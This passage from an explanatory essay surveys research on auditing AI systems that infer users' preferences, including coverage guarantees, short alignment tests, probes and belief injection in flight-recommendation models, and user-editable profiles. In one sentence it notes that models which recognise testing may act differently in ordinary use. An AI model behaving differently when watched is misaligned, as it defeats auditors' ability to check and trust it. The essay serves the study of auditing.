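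The guarantee is also only an average over people. If the lists include the right flight 92% of the time for 98% of people and never for the other 2%, they still reach 90% overall. Calibrating on one person's own choices would give a guarantee for that person, but a 90% list can't leave anything out until the person has supplied at least nine choices. Researchers are working on this shortage of data. *CAOS* (Waldron, 2026) combines several predictors that each adapt from one labelled example, and proves that the coverage still holds. *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction* (Deng, Park and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that learns from its context to produce short lists. Waldron tested on facial landmarks and text classification, and people's choices may be harder because their tastes change.

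The auditor should also test whether the system detects when a person fits none of its types. One way is to pay participants to follow an unusual rule, such as avoiding a particular airport, and record how often the system asks a question or declines to recommend. The auditor should record the same rate for ordinary participants, because a system that questioned everybody would catch every unusual person.

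As the stop-averse traveller showed, Bayes' rule doesn't provide this alarm, so the system needs a separate check on how well the best type explains the record. That traveller's first ten choices wouldn't have raised the alarm. After 30 choices in the same proportions, a thrifty traveller would have only about a 0.2% chance of taking the cheap flight so rarely, so a good system should raise the alarm by then. The check can still miss some people who fit the wrong type by coincidence. If the flight with the fewest stops had been the cheap one on nine menus in ten, counting cheap flights would never have raised the alarm.

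### A test with very few questions

Forty held-back choices are a lot to ask of each person, and many of them tell the auditor little. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out when a short "driver's test" could establish that a system acts on a person's values. They call a system aligned to within ε if, in every situation s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

where V*(s) is the value, by the person's own standard, of acting ideally from s onwards, and V^π(s) is the value of what the system does. With ε at zero, the alignment is exact.

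An example with flights shows why a few questions can be enough. Suppose a traveller would pay up to $150 to avoid a stop, and always chooses between two flights that differ by one stop and a multiple of $100. The auditor asks the system whether it would accept a stop to save $200, and whether it would pay $100 more to avoid one. If it answers yes to both, it values avoiding a stop at between $100 and $200 and will agree with the traveller on every such choice, so further questions would be redundant. Brown and colleagues prove that tests of this kind work for any number of features, and they use linear programming to remove redundant questions. In a small grid world with a goal, open ground and water, two questions were enough.

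The proof makes strong assumptions. The system must always choose what scores best on some fixed reward, that reward must be a weighted sum of features that the person also uses, and the tester must know the person's weights. If the traveller also cared about how an airline treats its staff, a system whose features left that out could pass the test and still book the wrong flight. Watching actions alone can't prove exact alignment, because a system that acted correctly once might act differently the next time in the same situation.

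Brown and colleagues prove that two queries can establish approximate alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and rewards. The tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the system would do in it, and no auditor of a commercial assistant could do that.

When the tester doesn't know the person's weights, the test has to rely on preferences collected from the person. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests distinguished aligned from misaligned rewards with 100% accuracy, one of them with only six questions. A pilot with real people's judgements reached 72% accuracy. An audit of a value-inference procedure would also need a new test for every person, because a question that distinguishes aligned from misaligned rewards for one person may be useless for another.

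### Looking inside the flight assistants

Models that recognize when somebody is testing them weaken all behavioural evidence, because they may act differently in ordinary use. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore offer auditors a useful example of a test that also examines a model's internal activity. They compared the two versions of Gemma 2 9B that Qiu and colleagues had trained, one on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses (here the Bayes-trained model) and one on the right answers (the answer-trained model). Tsvilodub and colleagues set four requirements for a genuine Bayesian decision maker:

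1. It acts as the Bayesian ideal would.
2. It represents the beliefs about the traveller that Bayes' rule prescribes.
3. It uses those beliefs when it recommends a flight.
4. It computes the choice from them correctly, by expected utility.

The expected utility of a flight o is its utility to each possible traveller, weighted by how probable that traveller is:

EU(o) = Σ_θ P(θ | choices so far) × U(o, θ)

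| Test | Bayes-trained | Answer-trained | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.33 by chance |
| Distance of the decoded belief from the Bayesian Assistant's (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 | About 0.66 for knowing nothing |
| Responds correctly to an injected belief | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.50 for never changing |
| Responds correctly to a belief taken from the other model | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 for never changing |
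| Recommends the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant when a formula makes the choice from the decoded belief | 0.86 | 0.78 | Own recommendations: 0.84 and 0.69 |

Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever the order of the evidence, so the researchers shuffled the first four rounds of the flight task. Neither model's agreement with the Bayesian Assistant changed significantly. They also replaced some of the traveller's choices with random ones. One random choice made no significant difference, but three lowered the agreement. The researchers had expected this drop, because such noisy evidence leaves the Bayesian Assistant itself uncertain. But the drop is weak evidence of Bayesian reasoning, since a perfect copy of the assistant would agree with it on any evidence.

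The models' errors are more informative. When the Bayes-trained model's choice differed from the Bayesian Assistant's, the model gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the assistant's last choice 17%. The answer-trained model gave them 48% and 26%, so its errors were less often the assistant's second choice.

To find the beliefs, the researchers trained probes, simple models that read a quantity from a network's internal activity. From the middle layers onwards, the probes could decode a belief about each of the four flight features in both trained models. They recovered far less from untrained Gemma, which suggests that they weren't just computing the belief from the text. But a model can encode a belief without using it to make choices. The decoded belief was not most accurate in the conversations where the model's choice probabilities came closest to the Bayesian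 Assistant's.

To test whether the models used their beliefs about the traveller, the researchers altered those beliefs. They averaged a model's internal activity over the 500 training cases with the strongest belief that, for example, the traveller liked short flights. They then blended this average into the activity at 33 positions in the text, across eight layers. A model responded correctly if it switched flights when the Bayesian Assistant would switch under the new belief, and otherwise kept its original recommendation. The Bayes-trained model often responded correctly. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. Changing a single position in a single layer also had almost no effect, so the belief seems to be spread across positions and layers. The answer-trained model did hardly better than if it had never changed its recommendation. However, the researchers had chosen the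 positions and layers to suit the Bayes-trained model, so the answer-trained model might keep a usable belief elsewhere.

Swapping beliefs between the models helped to separate the quality of each model's belief from how well the model used it. With the Bayes-trained model's belief, the answer-trained model improved from 0.52 to 0.61, but it should have reached 0.77 if poor beliefs had been its only weakness. Using the expected-utility formula to choose the flight from each model's own decoded belief raised agreement by only 0.02 for the Bayes-trained model but by 0.09 for the answer-trained one. The answer-trained model therefore contained more information about the traveller than it used. A behavioural test would have recorded only its poorer recommendations, and an auditor might have concluded that it needed more evidence about the traveller.

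The evidence from other models is mixed. Injected beliefs had some effect in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none in Qwen 2.5 7B. The formula added 0.03 for the Bayes-trained Llama and 0.10 for the answer-trained one, much as in Gemma. In Qwen it added 0.07 and 0.06, so the two versions barely differed.

Nearly every step of this audit checks the model against the Bayesian Assistant, which supplies the recommendations to agree with, the beliefs that the probes are trained to read, and the correct response to an injected belief. It can serve as the reference because the researchers knew every kind of traveller and how each one chose. No one has such a list for real people, whose choices often depart from the preferences they state. An error in the reference would also mislead the auditor. If the Bayesian Assistant included only thrifty and hurried travellers, a model that copied it perfectly would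 meet all four requirements and still misjudge a traveller who dislikes stops.

The order test is an exception, because it needs only the same evidence in a different order. An auditor could run it on real people's choices, as long as their tastes didn't change between those choices. Part of the injection test would also work on real people. The auditor can inject a dislike of stops and check whether the recommendations move towards nonstop flights, without knowing what any particular traveller wants.

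### Reading a chatbot's beliefs about its user

Researchers have also tried to read what ordinary chatbots infer about the people they talk to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. In conversations where language models played the users, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. Editing the chatbot's internal representation of the user changed its answers. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. Chen, Wu and colleagues later found similar representations in several open-weight chatbots (*What Kind of User Are You?*).

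The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the wording of the same kind of conversations, without access to the chatbot's internal activity, and it scored 92% to 98%. Garg proposes reporting a probe's score as

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is what simple features of the text can predict and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. If the floor is 94%, the ceiling 100% and the probe's score 96%, the result is one third. The role-played users had written their attributes into the conversations, so Garg concludes that the published scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The Hawaii experiment is better evidence, because it changed the internal activity and left the text alone.

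Probes trained on artificial users may also fail on ordinary conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that stated facts about the user outright. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations. The researchers' own method scored 0.67 on natural conversations. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it assigns to each answer. They then compress the model's internal activity into 128 numbers and insert these into a second copy of the model that hasn't been given the conversation. They adjust the compression through training until the second copy gives the same answers.

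The probes are trained to predict what the model believes about the user, so training them doesn't require knowing the truth about that user. The auditor still has to ask the person whether the belief is correct. Most of the attributes, such as education, interaction style and trust in AI, are also simpler than values. They are easier to capture in a multiple-choice question than what someone would endorse on reflection.

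Other researchers want to explain these inferences as well as detect them. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to interpret another model's internal activity, and it can reveal user attributes the other model has inferred. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined which neurons lead from a fact a user shares to a conclusion about, for example, their gender. Its examples were artificial because the method needs the model to state its belief outright.

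### Letting people correct the estimate

People can check a written profile more easily than a probe's output, but the profile may still be wrong. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), editing a user's profile shifted a language model's internal representation of that user. But when the researchers grouped 1,500 users by these representations, the groups reflected how the profiles were worded and matched the genres those users reviewed no better than chance.

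Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, had 18 regular ChatGPT users judge inferences about themselves. A separate program drew the inferences from the participants' chat histories, so ChatGPT may not have made the same ones. The participants rated 77.2% of 215 inferences as accurate, and 10.2% as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In some errors, the program read too much into a single event, treating a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about one participant and a one-off request as another's habit.

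Participants picked half of the inferences behind the 77.2%, and the program picked the rest for their sensitivity, so the figure isn't an accuracy rate for whole profiles. People may also accept flattering or vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone. An auditor could check for this by mixing in inferences about somebody else and counting how many of those the person accepts.

Participants also saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 inferences they had rated accurate. Some wanted to correct mistakes, and others would let an inference stand if they could restrict who used it. On a five-point scale, their average comfort was 3.75 with the AI platform using the inferences and 2.58 with advertisers using them. Hiding a profile may not keep it private, since *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes how outsiders can infer one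 from an agent's behaviour.

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed the chatbot's estimates with a confidence level for each, and let users change them. It gave the 19 people who tried it, mostly students and researchers, a greater sense of control and helped them notice biased answers. But such edits can have side effects. When Holmov and colleagues changed Llama 3.1 8B's estimate of one user attribute, the edit succeeded 78% of the time, but the model's answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time.

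An auditor can test whether correcting the inferred profile changes the recommendations. After a traveller replaces "prefers cheap flights" with "dislikes stops", the recommendations should change on menus where the two preferences favour different flights and stay the same on the others. The change should also last into later sessions. If the correction has no effect, something other than the visible profile must be driving the recommendations. If it works, the traveller has some control over them, although the correction may itself be mistaken, since people can be wrong about themselves. Corrections in the traveller's own words can also reveal concerns that neither the designers nor the auditor thought to list, such as how an airline treats its staff.
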